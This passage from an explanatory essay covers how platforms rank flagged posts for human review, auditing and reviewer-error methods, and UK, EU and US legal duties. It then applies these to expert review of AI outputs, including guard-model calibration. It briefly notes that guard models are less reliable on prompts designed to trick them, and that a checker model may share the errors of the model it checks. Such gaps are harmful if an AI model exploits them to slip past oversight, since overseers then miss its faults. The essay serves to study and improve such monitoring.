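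The 13% gain in Meta's live test came from the whole system, including the return to specialised models and the updates every five minutes, so we can't tell from it how much the exploration contributed. Avadhanula and colleagues compared the optimistic method with Thompson sampling, which picks at random among plausible estimates, in a simulator built on 30 days of past data, and chose the optimistic method. They don't say how the simulator handled posts that nobody had reviewed, where the two methods would differ most.

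Lykouris and Weng write that Meta's method relies on optimism alone and so has the weakness shown in their video example. Meta has not published how many reviews each type of post receives, so it is unclear whether this causes trouble in practice.

### The best labels for training are poor for measurement

Exploration can also mean labelling posts at random, but this is usually a wasteful way to train a classifier. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) tested methods that lawyers use to search large collections of documents for evidence, using 115,737 Wikipedia comments and 61,232 exchanges from the question site ASKfm, all already labelled. After each batch of reviews, the software retrained a classifier and chose the next batch at random, from the items with the highest scores, or from the items it classified with the least certainty. The paper compared how many reviews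 each method needed to find 80% of the violations.

Choosing posts by score cut review costs by 20% to 55%. For personal attacks, which made up 13% of the Wikipedia comments, choosing posts with uncertain scores worked best, because the highest-scoring posts were too similar to improve the classifier much. For rare violations, choosing uncertain posts and choosing the highest-scoring posts worked about equally well, since even the highest scores were uncertain.

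But every run started with one known violation of the type being searched for. For a new kind of abuse, someone has to find that first example, and a ranking trained on older kinds may not help. Yang and colleagues also note that in practice a team would use a random sample to estimate what share of violations it had found. Posts chosen for their scores can't provide that estimate, because choosing them that way makes them unrepresentative.

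### How a sample of views finds unflagged violations

Platforms already take random samples to estimate prevalence. Facebook draws a sample from everything users see, regardless of a post's score or whether anyone flagged it, and has people label it. The sample can therefore include violations that no classifier or user noticed. Facebook says that in some cases such posts account for more views of harmful content than slow review does.

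An outside advisory group of experts in statistics, criminology and other fields found the method sound. According to Plumb, in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the group compared measuring prevalence to the way police measure crime. It also judged Facebook's audits of its reviewers' accuracy well designed, "if executed as described", and asked for more figures, such as prevalence by region. A regional breakdown matters because a low worldwide average can hide a language in which the classifiers miss most violations.

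Sampling views tends to miss severe harms with small audiences. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to be drawn as a post with one view. That weighting is right for measuring what users see, but a threat that only its target reads will almost never appear in the sample. To find out what the queue missed, a platform also needs to sample the unreviewed posts themselves.

### Auditing 100 of 9,600 unread items

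Suppose 10,000 items enter a queue and reviewers read the 400 with the highest scores. The platform then draws 100 of the other 9,600 at random, and reviewers find three violations among them. Each sampled item represents 96 of the 9,600, so the estimate is 3 × 96 = 288 missed violations.

This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three violations. The table gives 95% confidence intervals from the standard exact method for proportions.

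| Audit result | Estimated violations among the 9,600 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 288 | about 60 to 820 |
| 30 in 1,000 | 288 | about 195 to 410 |
| 0 in 100 | 0 | 0 to about 350 |

The first result is still useful because it shows that the ranking almost certainly missed dozens of violations, and possibly hundreds. Even if an audit finds no violations, the ranking could plausibly have missed up to about 350.

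The audit also takes reviews away from the ranked queue. If reviewers had used those 100 reviews on the next items in the ranking and found 20 violations, the platform would have removed 17 more that day. In return, the platform gets an estimate that doesn't depend on the classifier, and three labelled violations of kinds the classifier may score too low. Lykouris and Weng object that reserving some reviewers for labelling wastes their time when the main queue is busy. That is a fair point about training, but an audit that stops whenever reviewers are busy would miss the periods when the queue skips the most posts.

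Random audits are likely to miss very rare harms. If five of the 9,600 unread items are credible death threats, a sample of 100 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would have to read about 4,300 items, or 45% of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A platform that worries about such threats therefore also needs targeted searches, and it can't treat a clean audit as evidence that there are none.

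### When most samples contain no violations

Facebook's researchers faced this problem when estimating how many violations remained after automatic removal. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, report that the company could collect only about 1,000 labels a day for each of its hundreds of policy groups. For some policies, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the remaining items broke the rules. At a rate of one in 10,000, a random daily sample of 1,000 would contain no violations about nine days out of ten.

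The researchers therefore combined up to 30 days of labels, which gives about 30,000 labels but can hide a sudden rise in violations. For the rarest violations, they reported an upper bound, which the true rate should exceed only 2.5% of the time. The company's earlier method, *bootstrapping*, repeatedly drew new samples from the existing labels. If those labels contain no violations, neither do the new samples, so the method gives an upper bound of zero.

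Torabi and colleagues instead grouped items into buckets by classifier score, estimated the violation rate in each bucket, and weighted the rates by bucket size. Each estimate starts from a mild assumption that violations are possible, so even a bucket with no observed violations gets an upper bound above zero. In simulations of a policy that 3 in 10,000 items violated, this approach worked well with about 20,000 labels or more, while bootstrapping kept setting the upper bound too low. For a policy that 26 in 10,000 items violated, the approach needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. The more common violation was harder to estimate, apparently because its rate varied much more between scores.

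Buckets help most where violations are concentrated at high scores. Suppose a high-scoring bucket holds 1% of posts and a low-scoring bucket holds the other 99%. Reviewers label 500 posts from each and find 25 violations in the first and none in the second. The high-scoring bucket contributes about 0.05 percentage points to the overall violation rate (5% of 1%). But finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.7% in the low-scoring bucket, which could contribute more than ten times as much, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about the posts that the ranking skips.

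### When the reviewers are wrong

All these estimates rely on reviewers' labels, and even a small rate of false alarms matters when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers in the audit of 100 items catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts. The corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%, which lowers the estimate of missed violations from 288 to about 243. If they wrongly flag 3% of harmless posts, all three findings could be mistakes. For a harm that occurs in one of 10,000 items, the 1% error rate would produce more than 100 false alarms for each violation caught.

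One remedy is to have several people review each item and go with the majority, but this takes a lot of time and treats careful and careless reviewers alike. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters), a statistical model that Facebook used instead. CLARA estimates how common each label is, how often each reviewer confuses one label with another, and which label is correct for each item. These estimates depend on one another, so CLARA infers the labels from its current estimates of the reviewers' reliability, uses those labels to update the reliability estimates, and repeats this many times.

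An example shows why reviewers' reliability matters. Suppose 10% of the posts in a sample break the rules, and a reviewer catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts. If this reviewer flags a post, the chance that it breaks the rules is only 50%. If a second reviewer with the same error rates also flags it, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to 90%. If the second reviewer instead catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags only 2% of harmless posts, the chance rises to about 98%.

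Facebook used this confidence to decide when to ask for another review. Stopping early on clear cases and spending the time on doubtful ones saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. Nguyen and colleagues also used the model to correct prevalence estimates and their confidence intervals for reviewers' mistakes.

CLARA helps less when reviewers make the same mistake. It infers their reliability largely from patterns of agreement in their decisions, so if they all follow the same misleading instruction, as the two reviewers of the Urdu newspaper's post may have done, their agreement counts as evidence of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes often depend on an item's difficulty, and were extending the model to allow for this.

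CLARA can also count a classifier's score as the opinion of an "artificial reviewer". Familiar posts then need fewer human reviews, but this could bring back the selective labels problem. If the classifier underrates the coded insult, its low score counts as evidence against a reviewer who correctly calls the post a violation. An audit of skipped posts would be safer if it left out the classifier's score and had specialists decide some of the sample independently. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) points out that auditors also disagree with one another, so even the specialists' decisions would not be a perfect standard.

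## Legal duties on the order of review

Platforms used to decide for themselves which flagged posts people would review first. Laws in Britain and the European Union now regulate parts of that decision, and the United States has set a deadline for removing one kind of content. These laws don't prescribe a scoring formula, so a platform may be able to comply and still leave a serious post near the back of its queue.

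### Britain requires a policy but sets no weights

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect British users from illegal content, and the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend ways to comply. The codes took effect on 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom*, an online record of policy changes. A service that follows the codes counts as meeting the duties they cover. A service may use other methods, but it must record how they meet the same duties.

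Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft from June that includes amendments not then in force, contains a short measure on the order of review. A service should prepare and apply a policy for prioritizing content, and consider at least:

- how to minimize the number of UK users who encounter an illegal item
- how severe the harm could be, including to children, and whether the item may involve one of the offences that the Act treats as priorities
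- how likely the item is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger reported it

These are close to the three factors Facebook announced in 2020, so the measure may change little for the largest platforms. Ofcom doesn't set weights for the factors or ask services to publish their policies. Two services could consider all three factors and still put the same threat to a private person at opposite ends of their queues.

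The measure applies to large services and to "multi-risk" services, which have a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm. The consultation draft defined a large service as one with more than 7 million monthly UK users, according to Digital Policy Alert. A small forum with a high risk of only one kind of harm is exempt, though every service must review suspected illegal content and remove it swiftly where it can.

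Ofcom wants people to check an appropriate proportion of the images that software has matched to known child sexual abuse material, and to start instead with the matches most likely to be mistakes. This follows the same logic as reviewing removed posts in order of (1 − *p*), because the service should already be taking the matched images down.

### Meta's objection to time targets

Ofcom also expects these services to set targets for speed and accuracy, and to provide enough resources to meet them. When planning resources, they should consider the languages their British users speak and the chance that outside events will suddenly increase the work.

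Meta told Ofcom that time targets conflict with prioritization, because a post's expected review time keeps changing as other posts enter the queue. It also argued that two violations of the same type can take very different amounts of work. The first objection is a strong one against a single deadline for all items. In the earlier example, with 1,000 new items a day and capacity for 600, no order of review can meet such a deadline. If the target is instead to review 60% within a day, the platform can meet it by choosing the quickest items.

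In its December 2024 explanation of the codes, Ofcom allowed services to set different targets for different kinds of content, which removes much of the conflict. A platform could aim to review possible threats to life within an hour and possible spam within a week, then rank posts within each group. The time is measured from when the service has reason to suspect that the content is illegal, so the targets don't require it to search for violations.

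Some respondents wanted stricter rules. The Marie Collins Foundation, a British charity that supports victims of online child sexual abuse, suggested a 24-hour target for removing abuse material. Ofcom declined to set baselines because it lacked evidence on what they should be for such a wide range of services, and feared that a poor choice could make users less safe. Google had described its measure of exposure, the share of YouTube views that go to content that breaks the rules, as its "North Star". Ofcom kept the general requirement for speed targets partly because measures of exposure are less relevant to harms aimed at one person, such as harassment.

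Civil liberties groups and several platforms warned that time targets would encourage services to remove too much. Ofcom responded by requiring an accuracy target as well. But Pinterest pointed out that a service could appear more accurate by rejecting valid appeals. This is a real risk if the service measures accuracy by how many appeals succeed.

### X met its targets, but Ofcom still had doubts

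In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted public commitments from X, formerly Twitter, on suspected terrorist content and illegal hate speech that people report through the platform's dedicated UK tool. X promised to review these reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, both measured over three months.

These targets allow long waits. If X reviewed 85% of reports after six hours each, the other 15% could wait an average of 126 hours, more than five days, and X would still meet both targets. The commitments don't require X to include the most dangerous reports in the faster 85%.

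X met both targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that the same material seemed to be reappearing, and that Ofcom would check X's figures with its own tests. Fast review does little good if the decision is wrong or the same content is soon posted again.

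Ofcom has also been investigating X since January 2026, after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Most of the 2026 revisions add measures and let services decide the order of review. One draft amendment covers software that matches known intimate images. When people review the matches, Ofcom wants services to consider the harm to the person shown and the effect of a mistaken decision on the user who posted the image. Another draft adds a crisis response measure, and the consolidated codes include a dedicated channel for law enforcement during a crisis. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put protections against illegal intimate images in place. In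 November, it announced stronger rules on child sexual abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

### The European Union gives trusted flaggers priority

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the order of review more directly, but only for some reports. National regulators can grant trusted flagger status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and report carefully. Platforms must prioritise notices that these organisations submit within their field of expertise, and decide on them without undue delay. A regulator can withdraw the status from a flagger whose notices are often inaccurate.

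Under the British codes, a service treats a trusted flagger's report as evidence that a post is illegal and weighs it along with severity and audience. Under the DSA, the report gets priority because of who sent it. This priority can help with posts that classifiers underrate, since an expert group may recognise a new coded insult that the software scores at 0.02. But legal priority doesn't guarantee speed or good judgement, and Meta's own Trusted Partner channel took eight days to act on the Haiti video.

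Prioritising some reports also leaves less capacity for the rest. If trusted flaggers sent 200 of the 1,000 daily items in the earlier example, reviewers would have time for only 400 of the other 800, so an ordinary report's chance of human review would fall from 60% to 50%. That may be worthwhile if trusted flaggers' reports are much more accurate, but reviewers could still see an expert's report of a minor violation before a neighbour's report of a serious one.

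The DSA also lets users complain about a platform's decision, whether it removed their post or left up a post they had reported. Platforms can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Software can still rank the complaints, but closing them unread, as Meta did with the appeals about the Sudan video and the image of the Indian public figure, would be harder to justify.

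### Why published error rates can't be compared

Under the DSA, platforms must report indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate for their automated moderation. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so twice a year, with a breakdown by official EU language. They must also report how many people moderate content in each language. These headcounts can show where reviewers are scarce, but someone who works in three languages may be counted three times, and the headcounts don't show how many hours each person spends on each language.

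The Act doesn't define an error. Ofcom notes that some services use appeals to track accuracy, citing reports from Twitch and Pinterest, including Pinterest's DSA report. Error rates calculated from appeals alone can vary widely depending on the denominator.

Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, and 1,000 of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 500 of the removals, and 300 of the appeals succeed. The table compares three ways to calculate the error rate, with figures that YouTube and Meta published separately from their DSA reports.

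| How errors are counted | Invented example | Real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of all removals | 3% | About 1.4% on YouTube, April to June 2020 |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 60% | 50% on YouTube, same period |
| All wrongful removals as a share of all removals | 10% | About 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram, June 2026 |

YouTube's 1.4% counts only the mistakes that creators appealed and YouTube then admitted, so it doesn't show that YouTube was more accurate than Meta. Even if platforms defined errors the same way, one that mostly removes copies of known spam would have a lower error rate than one that has to interpret political insults.

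These rates also cannot be attributed to ranking. They leave out harmful posts that waited too long, and they can fall simply because a platform raises its threshold for automatic removal. The DSA requires median handling times for notices and complaints, but a median can hide the slowest cases, as it did for Meta's trusted partners.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images, including realistic fakes, shared without the consent of the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the Act's rules for platforms on 19 May 2026. Once a platform receives a valid request from the person shown, or from someone they have authorised, it has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of (FTC, 2026).

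Meta closed many unread reports at 48 hours and left the posts up. A platform that does this with a valid request violates the Act. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide from the law firm Orrick, lists the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. Another firm, Reed Smith, points out that one complaint is enough to establish a breach if it shows that the person made a valid request and the image is still up. An outsider would find it much harder to prove that a platform reviewed the wrong post first.

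A fixed deadline can therefore lead reviewers to favour the oldest requests. Suppose five valid requests are waiting, and one specialist needs two hours to resolve each. The harm figures are in arbitrary units and depend on how fast each image is spreading and how it is affecting the person shown.

| Request | Hours already waited | Harm per further hour | Further harm if oldest goes first | Further harm if most harmful goes first |
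|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 1 | 2 | 10 (late) |
| B | 44 | 2 | 8 | 16 (late) |
| C | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 160 | 80 |
| E | 1 | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| Total | | | 700 | 236 |

Taking the oldest first meets every deadline but allows almost three times as much harm. Taking the most harmful first makes A and B late, which could cost the platform up to $106,176. A better compromise is to handle A and B first, because their deadlines are about to expire, and then E, D and C. This meets all five deadlines and reduces the harm to 520. With a second specialist, the platform could start with A and E, continue with B and D, and finish with C, which would reduce the harm to 220 and still meet every deadline.

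So the conflict is worst when a platform has too few reviewers or lets requests get close to their deadlines. The example also leaves out posts that have no deadline, such as a credible death threat. The law would not require the platform to review that threat before request A, even if the threat were far more urgent.

Shorter limits leave less room for ranking. In February 2026, India cut its limit for intimate images from 24 hours to two. If the five requests had arrived together under that rule, the specialist could have resolved only one in time. The platform would have had to remove the other images without human review or miss the deadline. The British codes require swift removal but set no deadline in hours, though the government announced plans in February 2026 for a 48-hour limit for intimate images.

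### When the law should set priorities

The best argument for legal priority rules is that most of the harm from an unread report falls on people other than the platform. View-based measures and commercial interests can also push reports from victims with small audiences down the queue. A victim can check whether an image is still up after two days, but can't inspect the weights a platform uses to rank reports.

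On the other hand, legislators can't know which posts are spreading or which reviewers are free, as platforms do, so a law that fixes the order in advance may be badly wrong in a crisis. Deadlines also attract false requests, because anyone who can trigger one can take up reviewers' time or get a lawful image removed. The US Act makes this worse by protecting platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so removing everything on request is cheaper and safer for them than checking carefully.

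A fixed deadline makes most sense when the harm doesn't depend much on how many people see the post and wrongly removing it does relatively little damage. Many intimate images meet both conditions, although the Instagram case showed that consent can be hard to judge. A fixed deadline is less suitable for news about an armed group, because a hasty removal can suppress legitimate reporting. For most content, separate time targets for each level of severity would be more useful than one deadline, if platforms also published how many reports missed each target and how many no one reviewed. Ofcom already asks services in its codes to set targets and monitor their own performance, but the measure on targets doesn't include publishing the results.

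## Applying these lessons to expert review of AI outputs

A hospital that uses a language model to draft letters, dosing tables and replies to patients has much the same problem as a platform with too many flagged posts. The model can write far more than the staff can check, so the hospital has to decide which drafts staff read first and which go out unread.

### What the ranking factors mean for an AI output

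| On a platform | For an AI output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm if the output is wrong and someone acts on it | Inference |
| Virality | How many people or later steps will rely on the output, or how often the same error recurs | Inference |
| Violation probability | Estimated chance that the output has a fault | Studies of language models as moderators |
| Holding cost | Harm done, or value lost, while the output waits | Inference from scheduling models |

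Most of this application to expert review is inferred from how platforms rank posts and has not been tested. The fault estimates are based on studies of models that moderate content, and those results may not hold for models that write dosing tables or software.

AI outputs can affect many people in two ways. One output can be widely read, like a viral post, as when 60 doctors consult the same dosing table. A chatbot can also give the same wrong answer in 60 separate conversations. This is more like the Colombian cartoon, where one bad database entry caused hundreds of removals. No single conversation looks important, so a ranking that scores each output alone would place all 60 too low.

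### Five drafts and time to review two

Suppose five drafts are waiting for review and the only available clinician has three hours. Each review takes an hour or an hour and a half, so the clinician has time for two. The numbers are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. For the training examples, "uses" means later chatbot answers that would repeat the fault.

| Draft | Chance of a fault | Harm per use if wrong | Uses | Review hours | Expected harm prevented | Per hour |
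|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with directions to a clinic | 60% | 1 | 300 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| Summary of a staff meeting | 45% | 2 | 20 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Examples for training a patient chatbot | 20% | 3 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 600 | 400 |
| Reply to one patient about mixing two medicines | 10% | 300 | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Dosing table for a children's antibiotic | 2% | 1,000 | 60 | 1.5 | 1,200 | 800 |

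If the hospital ranks by the chance of a fault, the clinician reviews the letter and the meeting summary and prevents an expected 198 units of harm. If it ranks by expected harm prevented per hour, the clinician reviews the dosing table and the training examples and prevents an expected 1,800 units, about nine times as much. Both figures assume that the clinician finds every fault and corrects it before anyone uses the draft.

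As with posts, the better ranking can make reviewers look less productive. The clinician has a 22% chance of finding at least one fault in the dosing table and the training examples, compared with 78% for the letter and the summary.

The result also depends heavily on the severity estimate. If the hospital rates a dosing error at 100 instead of 1,000, the table's score falls to 80 per hour and the table ranks below the letter. The clinician then reviews the training examples and the letter, preventing only 780 units. The same happens with any severity estimate below 225.

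An error in the estimated probability of a fault can cause the same problem. The dosing table ranks below the letter if its chance of a fault is estimated at less than 0.45% instead of 2%. These rates are hard to tell apart because even if 2% of such tables were wrong, a check of 100 would find no faults about 13% of the time. For rare but grave errors, a rule that someone checks every dosing table may be safer than a score that multiplies two uncertain estimates.

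### Holding an output until someone checks it

A harmful post usually does damage while it waits for review, but a draft does none if the hospital holds it back, although people may lose something by not having it. As in Lykouris and Weng's rule for posts, the value of reviewing a draft is the smaller of the loss from holding it and the loss from releasing it unread.

Suppose doctors can keep using the old dosing table for another day, with a loss of 50 units. Holding the new table is then much better than releasing it unread, which has an expected loss of 1,200. Reviewing it today prevents only the 50-unit loss, or 33 units per hour of review, so the letter should come first if patients need it tomorrow. The training examples can probably wait too if the next training run is weeks away.

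This works only if outputs are actually held until someone reviews them. A chatbot's answer normally reaches the user at once, and an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, may have sent an email or changed a database before anyone looks. Drafts also shouldn't be released automatically when time runs out, because the hospital would then release the ones it had considered too risky to release unread.

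Average quality can also be a poor guide to which outputs need review. Lykouris and Weng point out that a type of post that is clearly acceptable on average may deserve more reviews than a borderline type, if individual posts vary more. For example, suppose half of a model's meeting summaries do one unit of good and half do one unit of harm. Accepting or rejecting them all loses an average of 0.5 units per summary compared with judging each one correctly. Suppose also that 95% of the model's software changes do 10 units of good and 5% do 100 units of harm. Accepting every change is better than rejecting every change, but it still loses an average of five units per change, so reviewing a change is worth ten times as much as reviewing a summary. Lykouris and Weng expect their ideas to apply beyond content moderation, though their support for this is mathematical.

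A review can also be more useful for training the model than for correcting the output itself. If the model is trained on a clinician's correction to a trivial answer, that correction may affect thousands of later answers, and so may any mistake in it. The hospital would need to add this training value to the score or set aside some reviews for training, as in Lykouris and Weng's separate learning queue.

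### Errors that a model repeats and a checker shares

One model may write all of a hospital's drafts, whereas thousands of people write the posts on a platform, so the model's errors are correlated. If 100 drafts come from the same instructions and the correlation between their errors is 0.1, checking them measures the model's general error rate about as precisely as checking nine independent drafts (100 divided by 1 + 99 × 0.1). It is better to check a few drafts from each of many tasks than many drafts from one. When a reviewer finds a fault, looking for its cause may be more useful than reading the next draft in the queue.

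A hospital would probably use another language model to estimate which drafts are faulty. If the two models were trained on similar data, they may make the same errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drafts are faulty. A checker that catches 90% of them misses 50. But if 200 of them contain errors that the checker also makes, and it catches none of those and 90% of the rest, it misses 230. It would also rate those 200 drafts as unlikely to be faulty, so ranked review would put them at the back of the queue, and random audits would be the main way to catch them.

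*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, provides a small hint of such shared judgment. To check the benchmark's labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, models from different companies, relabel 150 items. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with each other at 0.92 and with the existing labels at 0.89 and 0.87. The gap is small, and some of the existing labels may be wrong. A model can also repeat the same mistake consistently, and Hu found that how often a model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question five times was a weaker guide to its mistakes than the probability it gave its answer.

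### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried to predict which of a language model's moderation decisions a person should check. The language model answers yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A small statistical model, trained on labelled examples, then estimates the chance that the decision is correct. It uses several signals, including the probability the language model gave its answer, the gap between its top two answers and the confidence it states in words. If the estimated chance is below a threshold, the decision goes to a person.

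The researchers tested this predictor on 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They used nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old by late 2026. They compared the predictor with trusting every decision and with simpler rules that each use one signal, such as the margin (the gap between the top two answers).

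The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on a test set of about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the published accuracy scores. In the last column, each uncaught error counts as one unit and each review as 0.64, the ratio that Bachar and colleagues used.

| Rule | Sent to people | Errors caught | Published cost | Cost if each error and review counts once |
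|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | $127 | 150 |
| Margin | 331 | 117 | $132 | 245 |
| Combined predictor | 148 | 105 | $38 | 140 |

The combined predictor made much better use of reviewers. About 71% of the decisions it sent them were wrong, compared with 35% under the margin rule. But the published savings are too large, because the cost formula double-counts the benefit of catching an error. Catching a $1 error with a 64-cent review should save 36 cents, yet the formula shows a gain of $1.36. When the benefit is counted once, the predictor saves about 7% compared with no review, and about 43% compared with the margin rule.

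The ratio of 0.64 is based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when undetected errors drive customers away. In the dosing table, an undetected error would cost far more than a review. If it cost more than about 15 times as much, the margin rule would beat the predictor at these thresholds, because the margin rule catches 12 more errors. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with severity, but their model uses the same cost for every error.

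Results on the videos were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor reduced the published cost from $51 under the margin rule to $40 by sending only 20 of about 300 videos to people, compared with 90 under the margin rule. Judging by the accuracy scores, the predictor caught roughly eight of the 45 errors, while the margin rule caught about 30. For two of the open models, the predictor saved no money compared with the margin rule.

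The "inconclusive" answers may be the most practical part of the method. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases where evidence is missing to senior reviewers, and using cases where the rule is unclear to improve the guidance. That could have helped in a case like the Urdu newspaper's, where the guidance didn't define the exception for news reporting. Asking the models to reason step by step, however, made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate.

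### Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good order

Hu compared models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven existing safety benchmarks. The models made very different kinds of mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Hu measured calibration by the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, then simulated sending the least confident half of each model's decisions to people.

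| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Average calibration gap | Error rate overall | Error rate in the half left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Qwen and OLMo have almost the same calibration gap, but human review helps Qwen far more because OLMo is often confident when it is wrong. Hu treats the Qwen result as indicative because the model ran at mixed numerical precision. Even so, a hospital choosing a model to rank its drafts should test how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as whether its confidence percentages are accurate on average.

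All six general-purpose models were overconfident. A common correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds of a model's answer by a constant. It reduced the calibration gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It can't change the order of decisions from a single model, but it can change the order in a queue shared by several models. With the constants Hu found, OLMo's 98% confidence becomes about 81%, while Llama's 99% becomes about 62%. Without the correction, Llama's answer would be ranked as the safer one.

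A large service also can't realistically send half of all decisions to people, and harmful items are normally much rarer than in the benchmark. If 1% of 10,000 conversations were harmful, Gemma's error rates would produce about 2,790 flags, of which only 93 would be correct. Real false alarm rates may be lower, because some benchmarks include harmless items chosen to look suspicious. But when harmful conversations are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can still leave a developer with a long queue of harmless ones.

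Specialised moderation models, called *guard models*, raised fewer false alarms in Hu's tests. But one of them, ShieldGemma, missed about half of the harmful items, partly because its rules cover only four types of harm. Hu also found that a change as small as swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the main direction of error in four of 12 tests.

Calibration can also depend on which model wrote the output. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The original Llama Guard had a calibration gap of about 10 percentage points on responses from Llama 2 and 49 on responses from another model, Solar. An organisation that changes the model producing its outputs therefore needs to test its guard model again. Calibration is also worse on prompts designed to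 trick a model. On such prompts, the guard model WildGuard classified most cases correctly but had a gap of about 35 points.

### How OpenAI reviews flagged conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT users. Automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff assess them in context, including earlier behaviour. Staff can ban the user, ask for a more detailed review, or dismiss or "deprioritize" the case as low risk. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

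OpenAI treats self-harm differently. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said the company was not referring such cases to the police, for privacy reasons. OpenAI has since begun to let adults name someone it may alert. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that a trained person will review every alert before it goes out, with a target of under an hour. The alert is an output that OpenAI holds until someone has checked it, and a short deadline makes sense because waiting can be dangerous.

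These descriptions leave out the weights and the number of flags that staff never read, and the company's European disclosures don't provide them either. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that people supplement its automated tools but doesn't give the order of review. The published handling times can also mislead. According to the letter, OpenAI calculates the figure for a broad category of complaints by taking the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. If two subcategories with ten reports each have medians of one hour, and a third with 980 reports has a median of 50 hours, the published figure is one hour.

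Some volumes are public. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Like the platforms' counts of removed posts, this figure excludes cases the company missed.

### Flagged, reviewed and not referred

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who, over several days, had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school.

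O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" its threshold for referral required. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated the case and that some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized for not alerting the police.

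Survivors and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. The survivors' lawsuits allege that a safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The suits also claim that OpenAI's head of global affairs took part in the original decision, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

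Whoever made the decision, the order of review probably wasn't why the account went unreferred. People reviewed the account about eight months before the attack and discussed it at length. Reviewing it sooner would have led to the same debate under the same criteria. OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new rules.

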